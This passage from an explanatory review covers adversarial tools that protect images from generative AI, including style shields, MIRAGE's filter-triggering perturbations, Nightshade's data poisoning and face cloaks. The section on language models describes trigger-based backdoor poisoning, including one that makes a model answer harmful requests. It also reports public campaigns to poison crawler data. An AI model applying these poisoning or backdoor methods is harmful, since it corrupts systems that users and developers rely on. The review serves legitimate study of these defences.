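Liang and Wu tested each part on Van Gogh paintings against two common copying methods: textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for the style without changing the generator, and DreamBooth, which retrains the generator's denoiser. The table shows precision, roughly the share of 50 generated pictures that resembled the originals, so lower numbers mean better protection. The last column gives the DreamBooth results when the imitator first cropped the edges of each painting and enlarged it to its original size.

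| What the shield aimed at | Textual inversion | DreamBooth | DreamBooth, cropped pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Encoder | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Denoiser | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Both, default balance | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

When the denoiser was left unchanged, perturbations aimed at it worked best. When DreamBooth retrained the denoiser, perturbations aimed at the encoder worked better, probably because DreamBooth doesn't change the encoder. The default method, which combines the two, did best against DreamBooth but worse than either one alone against textual inversion. Liang and Wu suspect that the two partly interfere with each other. Cropping weakened all three methods. The tests cover only one painter, so the exact figures matter less than the general pattern.

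Van Le, Phung and colleagues (2023) built Anti-DreamBooth to protect faces. Someone with four photos of a person can use DreamBooth to link their face to a rare made-up word, then generate that person in any scene. Anti-DreamBooth perturbs the photos to raise the denoiser's error. Because the denoiser changes as it trains on those photos, the tool imitates the training while it computes the perturbation. It repeats three steps:

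1. Train a copy of the surrogate model on unaltered photos of the person.
2. Use that copy to adjust the perturbation so that the denoiser's error rises.
3. Train the surrogate itself on the newly perturbed photos, so that it goes through roughly what the imitator's model will.

The team tested this on 50 people from each of two face datasets, with four protected photos per person. Protection raised the share of generated pictures in which a detector found no face from 7% to 63% on one dataset, but only from 10% to 31% on the other, so the result depends a good deal on the photos. Forty participants also looked at sets of six pictures generated from the first dataset. On average, they rated 4.72 of the six as good quality without protection and 0.42 with it, and the number they thought showed the right person fell from 3.70 to 1.16.

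Van Le and colleagues also tried pulling the photos toward a single target picture, as Fawkes does with embeddings, and found it hardly better than no protection. Mixing in unprotected photos quickly weakened Anti-DreamBooth. When one of the four photos was unprotected, the detector found no face in 50% of the generated pictures, and when three were unprotected, that figure fell to 8%. Glaze held up much better in its own test with mostly unprotected pictures. The two tests used different measures, but a forged photo may also succeed more easily than a forged painting, since it can do harm as soon as people recognise the face.

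### Edited photos and sexual deepfakes

Editing a single photo takes almost no effort, unlike fine-tuning, and in 2026 it became a public scandal. Image generation and editing in Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, became available to all users in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described by Rankin (2026) in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. By January, users were making realistic sexualised pictures of real people. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, they used ordinary photos posted online, and the victims included women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors.

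In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that such deepfakes were still on the service. Virginia and Oregon sued in November. Virginia's attorney general alleged that the companies had removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. The company replied that it had promptly tightened protections when people found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police.

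Researchers had proposed a shield against such edits three years earlier. Salman and colleagues' tool, PhotoGuard, comes in two versions. The simpler one aims at the encoder and searches for a small change δ that

minimises ‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖²,

where z_target can be the encoding of a plain grey image. The generator then edits the photo as if it were almost blank. It still follows the prompt, though. When the team asked for a photo of two men at a tennis match to become a wedding picture, the result had obvious flaws but the men still wore wedding suits. The stronger version replaces the encoder in the formula with the whole generator, so that the finished edit itself comes out grey or as noise. In the same example, the suits disappeared. This version needs gradients through every denoising step, which exceeded the memory of the team's largest graphics chip, so they used only a few steps.

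The team compared 60 edits of protected photos with the same edits of unprotected ones, using Stable Diffusion and the same random starting point each time. On a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical, the pairs scored 0.58 for the encoder version of the shield and 0.50 for the stronger version. Random noise of the same strength gave 0.75. These scores show that the shield changes the edit, but not that the person in the photo is unrecognisable or that the result is harmless. The main test had no human judges.

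Salman and colleagues expected that cropping, rotating or filtering an image would weaken its protection, and that the protection would fail against future models. They proposed that the companies that build generators offer a protection service and train each new model to keep failing on photos already protected. This would extend the protection to future models, but only those whose makers take part.

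The photos that most need protection now go to commercial image editors that outsiders cannot inspect. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar et al., 2026) found that PhotoGuard and similar shields gave almost no protection against the editors of OpenAI, Google and xAI. Finding a protective perturbation by sending test images to these services would take thousands of requests and cost more than $50 per picture.

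MIRAGE therefore leaves the generator alone and targets the filter in front of it. Commercial editors check each uploaded image and refuse to edit it if it appears to break their rules. MIRAGE perturbs an ordinary photo so that the filter mistakes it for prohibited content. The method collects a set T of prohibited pictures and descriptions, and searches for the change δ that

maximises the sum over i of φ_i(x + δ, T), with no colour value changing by more than 16 of its 255 steps.

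Each φ_i uses one of several open surrogate models to measure how similar the photo's embedding is to the embeddings of prohibited material. Sexual content worked best as the target because the filters are strictest about it. Filters usually shrink a large photo before checking it, so MIRAGE computes the perturbation on both the shrunken photo and full-size pieces of the original. With a fainter perturbation, this raised Grok's refusal rate from 17% to 75%.

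In tests on 148 images in June 2026, the three editors refused more than 88% of requests. The requests were harmless, such as putting a person in an office. A working filter should already refuse openly sexual requests, so MIRAGE mainly adds protection against edits that an editor would otherwise allow. This protection depends on companies keeping their filters strict. Nasery and colleagues expect them to, because the companies would rather refuse too much than face lawsuits, but warn that filters can change without notice. A person who uses MIRAGE gives up editing the published copy with these services, and a social network's own filter might also mistake the photo for pornography.

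### Photos turned into video

Generators can now animate a single photo, and a shield that only makes the video ugly may leave the person recognisable. *I2V-DETACH*, by Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), takes this as its starting point. An image-to-video model refers back to the source photo at every denoising step. It does so through attention, a mechanism that lets each part of the video draw information from other parts and from the photo. The perturbation aims to cut this link. It minimises

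(average attention score from the video to the photo) − λ × (average attention score within the video),

with λ set to 1. The first term makes the video rely less on the photo, and the second makes its frames rely more on each other. The method concentrates on the first tenth of the denoising steps, when the model settles the rough layout of the video. In one model, the share of attention going to the photo fell from 8.7% to 1.5%.

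Lee and colleagues tested 100 images, 80 of them showing people, on three open video models and compared their shield, I2V-DETACH, with four others. No colour value could change by more than 8 steps. On the model CogVideoX, I2V-DETACH lowered an automatic score of similarity between the photo and the video from 89.2 to 65.5 out of 100, while the best of the other shields lowered it to 78.4. The generated video often still matched the prompt but no longer showed the person in the photo. Twenty paid raters scored how faithfully each video kept the content of the photo, from 1 to 5. Videos made from images protected by I2V-DETACH scored between 1.5 and 1.6 on the three models, and those made with the other shields scored between 2.5 and 4.3. The code for two of the other shields is not public, so the team rebuilt them from details their inventors supplied, and the comparison may be a little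 unfair to those two.

The perturbation works much less well on models it was not computed for. In a test with 30 images on the commercial service Luma Ray, similarity fell only from 83.6 to 78.6. I2V-DETACH still outperformed the other four tools there, but a five-point drop leaves most of the resemblance in place. Even on the models it targeted, the perturbation sometimes changed only the background or the colours. For now, it mainly protects against people who run open models themselves.

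### What the tools cost their users

The first drawback for users is lower picture quality. Glaze's changes show most on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, so they affect cartoons more than oil paintings. In the Glaze survey, more than 92% of artists said they would post pictures cloaked at the default strength, and about a third would accept four times that strength, at which anyone can see the changes. Over 80% already posted with watermarks or at low resolution. "I am willing to sacrifice a bit image quality for protection," one wrote. People posting family photos may be less tolerant, but turning the strength down can remove the protection. When Van Le and colleagues cut the strength of Anti-DreamBooth to a fifth, it protected almost none of the faces.

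Computing time is a smaller problem for artists than for everyone else. Glaze took 1.2 minutes per picture on a good graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. Many artists work on phones or tablets, so its developers also run a free, invitation-only web service. Anti-DreamBooth takes about five minutes on a data-centre chip. I2V-DETACH takes about ten minutes per image on the same type of chip and uses 62 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer's graphics card has. Lee and colleagues tried to avoid computing a perturbation for each photo by using one ready-made perturbation for all of them, but this lowered similarity on CogVideoX only to 83.5, compared with 65.5 for individual perturbations. Few people could use such a tool unless a platform or a public service did the computing.

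The makers of Glaze say its protection is not permanent and that a future method may expose pictures that are safe today. They keep its code private to make attacks harder, and released version 2.1 after researchers published a way around the original. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) found that attacks could still overcome the upgraded Glaze 2.0 and Mist v2. Glaze also does little for styles that generators can already imitate well, such as Van Gogh's or a popular kind of anime. It was built to stop generators from copying individual artists, while Nightshade, a later tool, is meant to damage the models themselves.

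Imitators can also use work that established artists posted before Glaze existed. Shan and colleagues saw this problem as partly offset by how quickly artists add to their portfolios. More than 40% of those with work online expected that, if they started cloaking new pieces immediately, over a fifth of their total would be cloaked within a year. More than 81% said their style had changed during their career, and half of those were less concerned about someone copying their old style.

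## The case for poisoning the training data of image generators

Poisoning is meant to damage the image generator itself, whereas a shield such as Glaze disrupts only its handling of one artist's style. The artist alters her pictures so that if a company trains on them without permission, its model will draw ordinary things such as dogs or hats wrongly for everyone who uses it. Supporters argue that if enough artists do this, companies will find it cheaper to buy licences than to take pictures from the web.

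Shielding an artist's style and poisoning a base model need different tools. Glaze and Mist work on small fine-tuning sets in which most of the pictures carry a perturbation. The Chicago group behind Glaze also tried both tools on base models, the general-purpose models that companies train on huge datasets. The tools did little better there than ordinary pictures posted with false captions, according to group member Shawn Shan's doctoral thesis, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today’s AI Ecosystem* (2025). The group's poisoning tool, Nightshade, does not replace a shield either. University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) warns artists whose style might be copied not to post pictures treated with Nightshade unless they have also applied Glaze.

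### Making licences cheaper than scraping

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding et al., 2023) proposes its tool as a defence for people who have no other way to enforce a refusal to have their work used for training. Artists can join opt-out lists or post do-not-crawl notices on their websites, but model trainers can ignore both, and artists have no reliable way to find out whether they did. Large companies have promised to respect the notices, but smaller ones have little reason to do so.

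Nightshade's web page, which Boing Boing (2024) quoted, gives the project's goal as "not to break models, but to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data". VentureBeat quoted the team as describing a "small incremental price" on each picture taken without permission. Ben Zhao, one of the team's leaders, said on a University of Chicago podcast that Nightshade gives "a little bit of teeth to copyright".

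The argument for poisoning is that it can make scraping pictures cost more than licensing them. A company that scrapes can train on everything and accept some damage, or it can pay to find and remove the poisoned pictures, losing some good ones by mistake. If filtering and the damage from any poisoned pictures it misses cost more than licences, the company should buy licences, which also let it get clean files directly from the artists. In an interview for *Meet Nightshade* (Keegan, 2023), Shan said that artists also win if companies filter, "because they remove the data that we don't want them to train on".

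But artists gain different things from filtering and licensing. A cheap, accurate filter that discards poisoned pictures would give artists a working opt-out but no income, because the company could still train on everyone else's pictures. A filter that cleans the pictures instead would give artists neither, and TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) describes a tool that detects and removes Nightshade's changes automatically. So the case depends on how much Nightshade costs a company in practice, which AI Business' *The Insidious Way Artists Can Thwart AI Training on Their Art* presents as the pivotal question. In Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*, Zhao said only that the extra cost could "theoretically" push companies towards paying.

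### How Nightshade works

The simplest way to poison a generator is to post pictures of cats captioned "a picture of a dog". A model that trains on enough of them starts drawing cats when someone asks for a dog. The effect on Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used open generator, was clear with 1,000 such pictures but not with 500.

Mismatched captions are easy to catch. Trainers already clean their data with alignment models, which score how well a caption fits its picture. In Shan's tests, one such model flagged 89% of the mismatched pairs and 10% of the clean ones. False captions also mislead blind visitors, whose screen readers read them aloud.

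Nightshade keeps the true caption and changes the picture instead.

1. **Choose two concepts.** One is the concept to damage, say "dog". The other is what the model should draw in its place, say "cat".
2. **Collect pictures of the first concept.** These are real pictures of dogs with captions that clearly refer to dogs.
3. **Make anchor images.** The software prompts an undamaged generator for "a photo of cat" several times.
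4. **Hide the second concept in the first.** The software pairs each dog picture x with an anchor image x_A and searches for the change δ that

   minimises D(Φ(x + δ), Φ(x_A)), with the visible difference kept below a limit p.

D is the distance between embeddings. As in Glaze, Φ is the image encoder and the limit on the perturbation is measured with LPIPS. The tests set this limit at 0.07, slightly looser than Glaze's 0.05. People still see a dog with an accurate caption, but the encoder gives the picture an embedding like a cat's, and the generator learns to connect that embedding with the word "dog".

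The alignment model caught only 47% of Nightshade's pairs at the same rate of false alarms, and removing those lowered the attack's success rate by less than 4%. Shan attributes this to alignment models relying on broad features while generators' encoders rely on fine detail, so a change that fools one may barely affect the other. Replacing every caption with a software-written one didn't help much either, because the software still recognised the dog and often wrote a caption that kept the poison working. Shan noted that a trainer might do better with an alignment model built to respond to the same features as the generator's encoder.

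Artists can use Nightshade without understanding how it works. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* explains that the software suggests a picture's main subject and the artist corrects the suggestion to a single word, which she should then put in the caption or nearby text. The guide advises against announcing that a picture is poisoned, since trainers could then filter it out. It also warns that a 20-minute job can take five hours on a computer that is busy with other programs. Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator who has lost clients to AI-generated images, told Scientific American that she runs every new piece through Nightshade and then Glaze. She called the visible changes to her work a "necessary sacrifice".

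### Why a few hundred pictures can be enough

Shan and colleagues pointed out that in a dataset with billions of pictures, only a tiny part concerns any one concept, often just thousands of pictures. Poisoned pictures of dogs therefore mainly have to outweigh the clean pictures of dogs, and the rest of the dataset matters much less. Older poisoning attacks on classifiers often needed close to 20% of the training set, which no group of artists could supply for a dataset this large.

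The anchor images also help because they are generated from a single short prompt, which makes them more alike than real photos of cats, where pose, background and light vary. Pictures perturbed to match the generated images all push the model in roughly the same direction, while real photos would push it in many slightly different ones.

The Nightshade paper tested its attack on four image generators: a small one trained from scratch and three existing ones, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, each trained further on 100,000 more images. The attack counted as successful if an automatic classifier found the wrong concept in the generated picture. With 200 poisoned pictures per concept, it succeeded 87% to 96% of the time when the poison was computed on the same type of model as the target, and 72% to 90% of the time when it was computed on a different type. It also worked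 on varied prompts, such as requests for a blue dog or a dog in the Amazon rainforest.

### How the damage spreads

A model whose concept of "dog" has been poisoned also draws puppies wrongly, because "dog" and "puppy" have similar embeddings. The table shows how often Stable Diffusion XL drew the wrong thing for concepts at different distances from the poisoned one. "Puppy" is 1.9 from "dog", "husky" is 3.5 and "wolf" is 6.2.

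| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 poisoned pictures | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Poisoning one concept can also damage others that are only loosely related. After the team poisoned "fantasy art", the model wrongly drew dragons and paintings in the style of the fantasy artist Michael Whelan, although neither prompt contained the poisoned phrase. Prompts for Van Gogh's style still worked. Because the damage spreads, a trainer can't repair the model just by blocking one word. Artists can also damage a model together more easily, since someone who poisons "puppy" adds to the work of someone who poisons "dog".

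The Nightshade study claims that many separate attacks can together ruin a whole model. The team poisoned randomly chosen nouns in Stable Diffusion XL, using 100 pictures for each noun. With 250 nouns poisoned, a score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24, below the 0.26 of a generator from 2017. With 500, it fell to 0.21, close to the 0.20 that random noise scores. Even prompts that nobody had attacked, such as "a person" or "a painting", gave badly degraded pictures.

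### Would it work on a full training run?

Poisoning 250 nouns with 100 pictures each takes 25,000 pictures. If the team used the same 100,000-image update as in its other tests, poisoned pictures made up between a fifth and a quarter of the training data for that update, about the share older attacks needed. So the collapse of the whole model is much weaker evidence about web-scale training than the damage to single concepts is.

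Even a single concept can take more than a few hundred poisoned pictures to corrupt. In the model trained from scratch, the number needed for 90% success rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, at about 2%. If the ratio holds at larger scales, a concept with 10,000 clean pictures would need 200 poisoned ones, and a concept with 500,000 would need 10,000. One artist can't supply 10,000 pictures of dogs, but a crowd might. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. The user guide suggests giving all pictures with the same tag the same false concept, so that, for example, every car looks like a cow to the model. This would let strangers work together without arranging anything.

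The best test on a web-scale image dataset, reported in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), used a CLIP model, which matches pictures with text but doesn't generate anything. The researchers trained it on their own copy of LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million captioned pictures, after replacing 1,000 of the pictures (0.00025%) with poisoned ones. They tried to make the model mislabel one chosen picture and succeeded 60% of the time. This is much easier than changing what a model draws for "dog", so the result shows only that a huge dataset doesn't make poison harmless.

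Getting poisoned pictures into such a dataset is fairly cheap. LAION-400M is a list of web addresses, and whoever controls an address can change the picture there after the list comes out. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of the dataset this way (about 40,000 pictures) at roughly $60. Artists with their own websites already control some of these addresses, but they can't change copies that a company has already downloaded. Brown Political Review argued that trainers mostly use established datasets free of poison, and could turn to video frames if poisoned pictures became common. Shan's answer, in the interview with Keegan, was that a model can't stay stuck in 2023 and its makers will eventually need new pictures.

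Published attacks on image generators tell us little about full training runs. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) found that most of them target fine-tuning instead.

### What experiments on language models add

Researchers have tested the effect of scale on poisoning much more carefully in language models than in image generators. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. As is normal, bigger models got more training text, so the biggest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

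The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. The team wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after the trigger. A poisoned model was meant to write normally until the trigger appeared in a prompt, then produce gibberish.

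The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The team trained 72 models, repeating each setup three times and varying the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the team taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, to answer harmful requests followed by a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

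This suggests that larger datasets may not dilute poison, and there is no obvious reason why image models should be immune. But it doesn't follow that 250 pictures could spoil any generator. A text trigger is normally a phrase that hardly ever occurs in clean text, so the training data contains almost nothing to counteract the poisoned documents. Clean pictures of dogs, however, do counteract poisoned ones, which probably explains why Nightshade needs more poison as the number of clean pictures increases. The closest equivalent to a text trigger might be the name of a new cartoon character, for which few clean pictures exist, so a small amount of poison would be more useful to a film studio than to an illustrator who draws dogs and castles.

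A backdoor would also be a poor deterrent. People who never type the trigger never see the gibberish, so the company loses nothing. Artists who want to deter companies need damage that ordinary customers notice, but companies can notice it too. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that companies add later. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

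### Poisoning campaigns in 2026

It is not publicly known whether Nightshade has damaged any commercial image generator. The account of the tool's release in Shan's thesis reports downloads and talks with companies that want to use it on their own pictures, but no damaged product. Damage could easily go unreported. Companies say little about their training data, and one that found a new model drawing cats when asked for dogs could keep selling the old version while it looked for the cause. Shan told Keegan that the team couldn't tell whether companies saw poisoning as a serious problem or had already found ways around it.

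Campaigns against language models have been more public. In January 2026 a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to poisoned text. According to Futurism, a source for the project said its members work for major US AI companies. *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* traces the idea to the study by Souly and colleagues. Poison Fountain aims to damage AI systems, and has not offered to stop if companies pay for licences. It is unclear how many websites have joined.

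Other efforts are less organised. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, notes that some fan fiction writers have written sexually explicit stories as poison. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reported in August that a Reddit group devoted to poisoning had gathered 46,000 followers since January. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Wilkowski's *AI poisoning* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Google's AI Overviews presented as real an invented cat that wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese.

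Neither case is good evidence that anyone has damaged a model's training. AI search tools often answer questions by looking up web pages and summarising them, so one false page can produce a false answer even if the model's training is undamaged. The page's author can cause false answers within days, and the search company can fix the problem by dropping the page.

### Who bears the damage

Many people who use a poisoned model had no part in the scraping. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a huge risk of collateral damage. The severity of the harm depends largely on whether users can see the error. Someone who asks for a dog and gets a cat notices the mistake at once and loses a minute, but someone who reads that the president is dead, or who gets subtly wrong medical advice, may believe it. Collateral damage is therefore a much stronger objection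 to campaigns that spread false text than to Nightshade, at least while the wrong pictures are obviously wrong.

The people who poison images might not always be artists. The Nightshade study suggested that a company could poison the term "luxury cars" so that generators draw Teslas, which would be free advertising that few users would recognise as an attack. When Keegan raised this, Shan compared it to copy-protection technology, which companies have also misused. Shan accepted that there might be some collateral damage but thought it was worth it because artists have so little power now. That answer is reasonable for artists but less convincing for large companies, which can use the same tool and already have lawyers to protect their pictures.

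Poison may also hurt open models, which anyone can download, more than closed commercial ones. Developers of open models often rely on public datasets such as LAION's, which list the web addresses of images. Outsiders can poison these datasets by changing the pictures at those addresses. People protecting their images have to compute perturbations on open models, and in Shan's tests these generally worked best against models of the same type as the one used to compute them. Large companies can afford filters, private archives and licences that university labs and small developers often can't, so poisoning could leave the biggest companies with less competition.

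Artists can fairly answer part of this objection by pointing out that the people who copied Hollie Mengert's style used an open model. It makes little difference to an illustrator whether a model trained on her work without permission is free or sold by subscription. But the economic argument works only if the trainer can afford licences. A developer with no money for pictures can only give up or use older data. No study seems to have measured whether poisoning harms open models more, so this objection is based on how the tools work, not on observed harm.

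### Is poisoning legal?

Breen reported in *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models* that some critics called Nightshade "illegal" hacking when it came out. The law is unclear, and the question appears to be untested in court. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit information or code and so intentionally cause unauthorised damage to a protected computer. Courts could count almost any computer connected to the internet as protected. British computer-misuse law might apply too. The EU's AI Act doesn't settle the matter, because its provisions on data poisoning require developers to guard against poisoning but don't address people who post altered pictures.

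A prosecutor could argue that an artist who uses Nightshade intends to damage someone's model. The user guide calls the tool a "poison attack" and advises users not to label their pictures, which could support that argument. But the artist only posts her own picture on her own page. She doesn't break into any system, and the picture does no harm unless a company chooses to copy it and train on it. She has not promised anyone that her work will be good training data. If she has an account with the AI company, its terms of service may forbid interference with its models, but an artist without an account has not agreed to those terms.

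AI companies could also try a copyright claim. *Protective Poison*, from the Allard School of Law, considers whether poisoned output could harm a company's honour and reputation, and concludes that AI models lack the rights that copyright law gives to people.

Intent may matter most in any criminal case. An artist can say she wanted to keep her work out of training sets, and that a company could have avoided all damage by respecting her opt-out. The organisers of Poison Fountain would find that harder to argue, since they have openly said they want to inflict damage.

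## The case that published images cannot stay protected

People who publish cloaked photos have to choose the perturbation before the model operator chooses how to process the photos. Once the operator has copied a photo, the perturbation on that copy never changes, but the operator can retrain its model, replace it or wait a few years for a better one. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that this is why tools like Fawkes and LowKey cannot protect people from facial recognition systems built on web photos.

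They also argued that the tools can do harm. Someone who would otherwise have kept her photos offline may post them because she trusts the cloak, which leaves her worse off than if the tool had never existed. This is a prediction about how people behave, and the paper's experiments only test models.

### The static and the dynamic game

To make the argument precise, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues wrote the contest down as a security game, which sets out who moves when and what counts as winning. The static version has one round:

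1. The protector takes photos X, which carry the correct names Y, and computes perturbed versions X_adv.
2. The operator collects X_adv and Y and trains a model f on them.
3. The operator gives f a new, unperturbed photo x of the protector, perhaps from a street camera.
4. The protector wins if f(x) is the wrong name and X_adv still looks close enough to X.

Earlier tests of cloaks had roughly this form. The dynamic version repeats the moves, because people keep posting photos and operators keep collecting them. In round i, the protector posts new photos perturbed with the current tool, Attack_i. The operator adds them to its collection from earlier rounds, chooses a training method, train_i, and may train on any part of the collection.

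Suppose that in round 5 the operator finds a method that resists the tools from rounds 1 to 4. It trains only on photos from those rounds and recognises the protector. When she switches to a much better tool in round 6, the operator can leave out her new photos until it finds a way to use those too. The old photos stay useful because faces change slowly. A model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30.

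Radiya-Dixit and colleagues deny that cloaking leads to an arms race. In an arms race each side can respond to the other's last move, but a better cloak only helps photos that nobody has copied yet. A cloak has to work against every model that anyone will run on the photo for as long as the face stays recognisable, so the operator of a face recognition system needs only one model that defeats it.

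As a hypothetical example, if each new generation of models has an independent 0.3 chance of breaking a given cloak, the cloak survives five generations with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, and ten with probability about 0.03. Even if the chance per generation is only 0.1, the cloak survives ten generations with probability of about 0.35. Real generations are not independent, since a cloak that exploits something many models share may outlast several of them. That would slow the decline but could not reverse it, because the operator can always go back to the model that broke the cloak.

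### Retraining on cloaked photos

An operator that knows about a cloaking tool can train a model to resist it right away. Fawkes is free software and LowKey has a public website, so anyone can cloak a set of photos and train on the results. People who publish cloaked photos usually never learn whether the cloak worked.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this on FaceScrub, a dataset of more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, they chose one celebrity to protect, cloaked the 70% of that person's photos that they treated as posted online, and left the rest unaltered for testing. The system gave each test photo the name attached to the posted photo with the closest embedding. The team averaged the results over 20 protected celebrities. With an ordinary feature extractor, the system misidentified protected people 55% to 77% of the time, depending on the tool, compared with 8%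 for unprotected people.

The team then cloaked photos of 265 other celebrities with the same tools and fine-tuned the extractor to name the person correctly in both the cloaked and original versions. The extractor also learned to ignore cloaks on people outside that group. Its error rate was no higher for protected people than for everyone else, and the same was true on a second dataset of 150 celebrities not used in the retraining.

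Making a model robust is usually much harder than it is in this case, because an attacker can compute new perturbations against the hardened version, whereas the perturbations in published images are fixed. An operator might do some of the retraining needed to resist them by accident, since many people have both cloaked and uncloaked photos online, and a model that trains on both learns to match them.

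Cloaks are also easy to detect. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector on photos of 25 people and tested it on photos of 20 others. For LowKey and for Fawkes at its strongest setting, the detector caught 99.8% of the cloaked photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked. At Fawkes's faintest setting, it caught 98.4%. A detector trained only on Fawkes also recognised LowKey's cloaks almost perfectly, but one trained on LowKey caught only 44% of Fawkes's. An operator could use a detector to throw out cloaked photos and keep any clean ones. The researchers also worried that police might take an interest in people because they use cloaks.

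A company that doesn't want to replace its most accurate model just to identify a few cloak users can run a robust model alongside it, using the robust model only when the accurate one finds no confident match. In tests, fewer than 2% of ordinary photos needed the second model, and the combined system was at least as accurate on ordinary photos as the accurate model alone. Cloak users could respond by working together, each making their photos resemble another user's so that the accurate model returns confident wrong matches. But the company could run its detector on the matched photo and, if it is cloaked, use the robust model instead.

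### Waiting for a better model

An operator may defeat cloaking without knowing about it, just by upgrading to a newer face recognition model. The first version of Fawkes, released in July 2020, substantially raised errors only on the feature extractor used to compute the cloaks. Version 1.0, released in April 2021, also worked against several established models but failed against MagFace, which was published a month earlier.

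LowKey did better and misled MagFace as well, but it mostly failed against a model the team made by fine-tuning OpenAI's CLIP on faces. This model misidentified people protected by LowKey 16% of the time, about twice its ordinary error rate, so a stalker would still get the right name more than four times in five. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues knew of no company using CLIP this way. They pointed out that a new cloak could target CLIP, though this would not protect photos already copied.

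They tested that last point. When someone used Fawkes 1.0 on every photo, the extractor it was designed to fool failed every time. When half the photos carried the older version of Fawkes and half carried 1.0, the same extractor erred only 6% of the time. The old photos were enough to identify the person, so the half a million people who had downloaded the first version could not regain their protection by updating.

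To follow the decline over a longer period, the team used ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures of objects and animals. It computed perturbations on four models available in 2015, which cut those models' accuracy from 93% to zero, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the first five guesses. A model from December 2015 scored 36% on the perturbed pictures, and one from October 2020 scored 86%. The trend was uneven, with some models from 2019 doing worse than some from 2018. The protection seems to have weakened gradually, rather than suddenly as in the invented example above. Face cloaks may lose their effect at a different rate.

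### Photos that nobody cloaked

All these tests assume that the protector cloaks every posted photo, which few people manage. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reported that a single uncloaked photo among the cloaked ones was enough to break current tools. In the earlier Fawkes tests, protection declined more gradually as the share of uncloaked photos rose. The difference probably comes from the type of recognition system. The main Fawkes tests used a classifier trained on all of a person's photos together, where cloaked photos can outweigh a few uncloaked ones. A system that looks for the closest match needs only one uncloaked photo to identify the person.

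An operator could therefore ignore everything posted since the first cloaking tools came out and match new pictures against older ones. Even a perfect cloak would not protect anyone who had clear photos online before then. This is less of a problem for a teenager in 2026, who may have few recognisable photos from that time, but she still depends on her friends, parents and school to cloak the photos they post of her. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that people need laws against invasive uses of facial recognition, since technical tools will not prevent those uses.

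### Where the argument applies

The argument concerns pictures that an operator can keep and reprocess. Someone who wears a computed pattern in front of a camera acts after, rather than before, the operator has chosen its model, and she can change the pattern if the model changes. With the invented figure from earlier, she would face a 0.3 risk of failure with each generation of model, and one failure would not undo her other successes. She loses this advantage if the camera's owner keeps the footage, because the recorded pattern is fixed and a later model can search the recording.

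Cloaks might resist retraining if each person's tool added a secret random element, because an operator that trained on some people's cloaks might then learn nothing useful about anyone else's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did not test this and called designing such a tool an open problem. Even with such a tool, the operator could still wait for a better model.

The experiments also used tidy data, with correct names on every photo and only one protector at a time. A company working from the open web has to deal with wrong names and bad pictures. But other test conditions helped the protector. The system had to rank the right name first, which is harder than including it in a list of candidates. The photos were also already cropped and aligned, so the cloaks did not have to survive an unknown system's own processing.

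### Do newer cloaks survive realistic processing?

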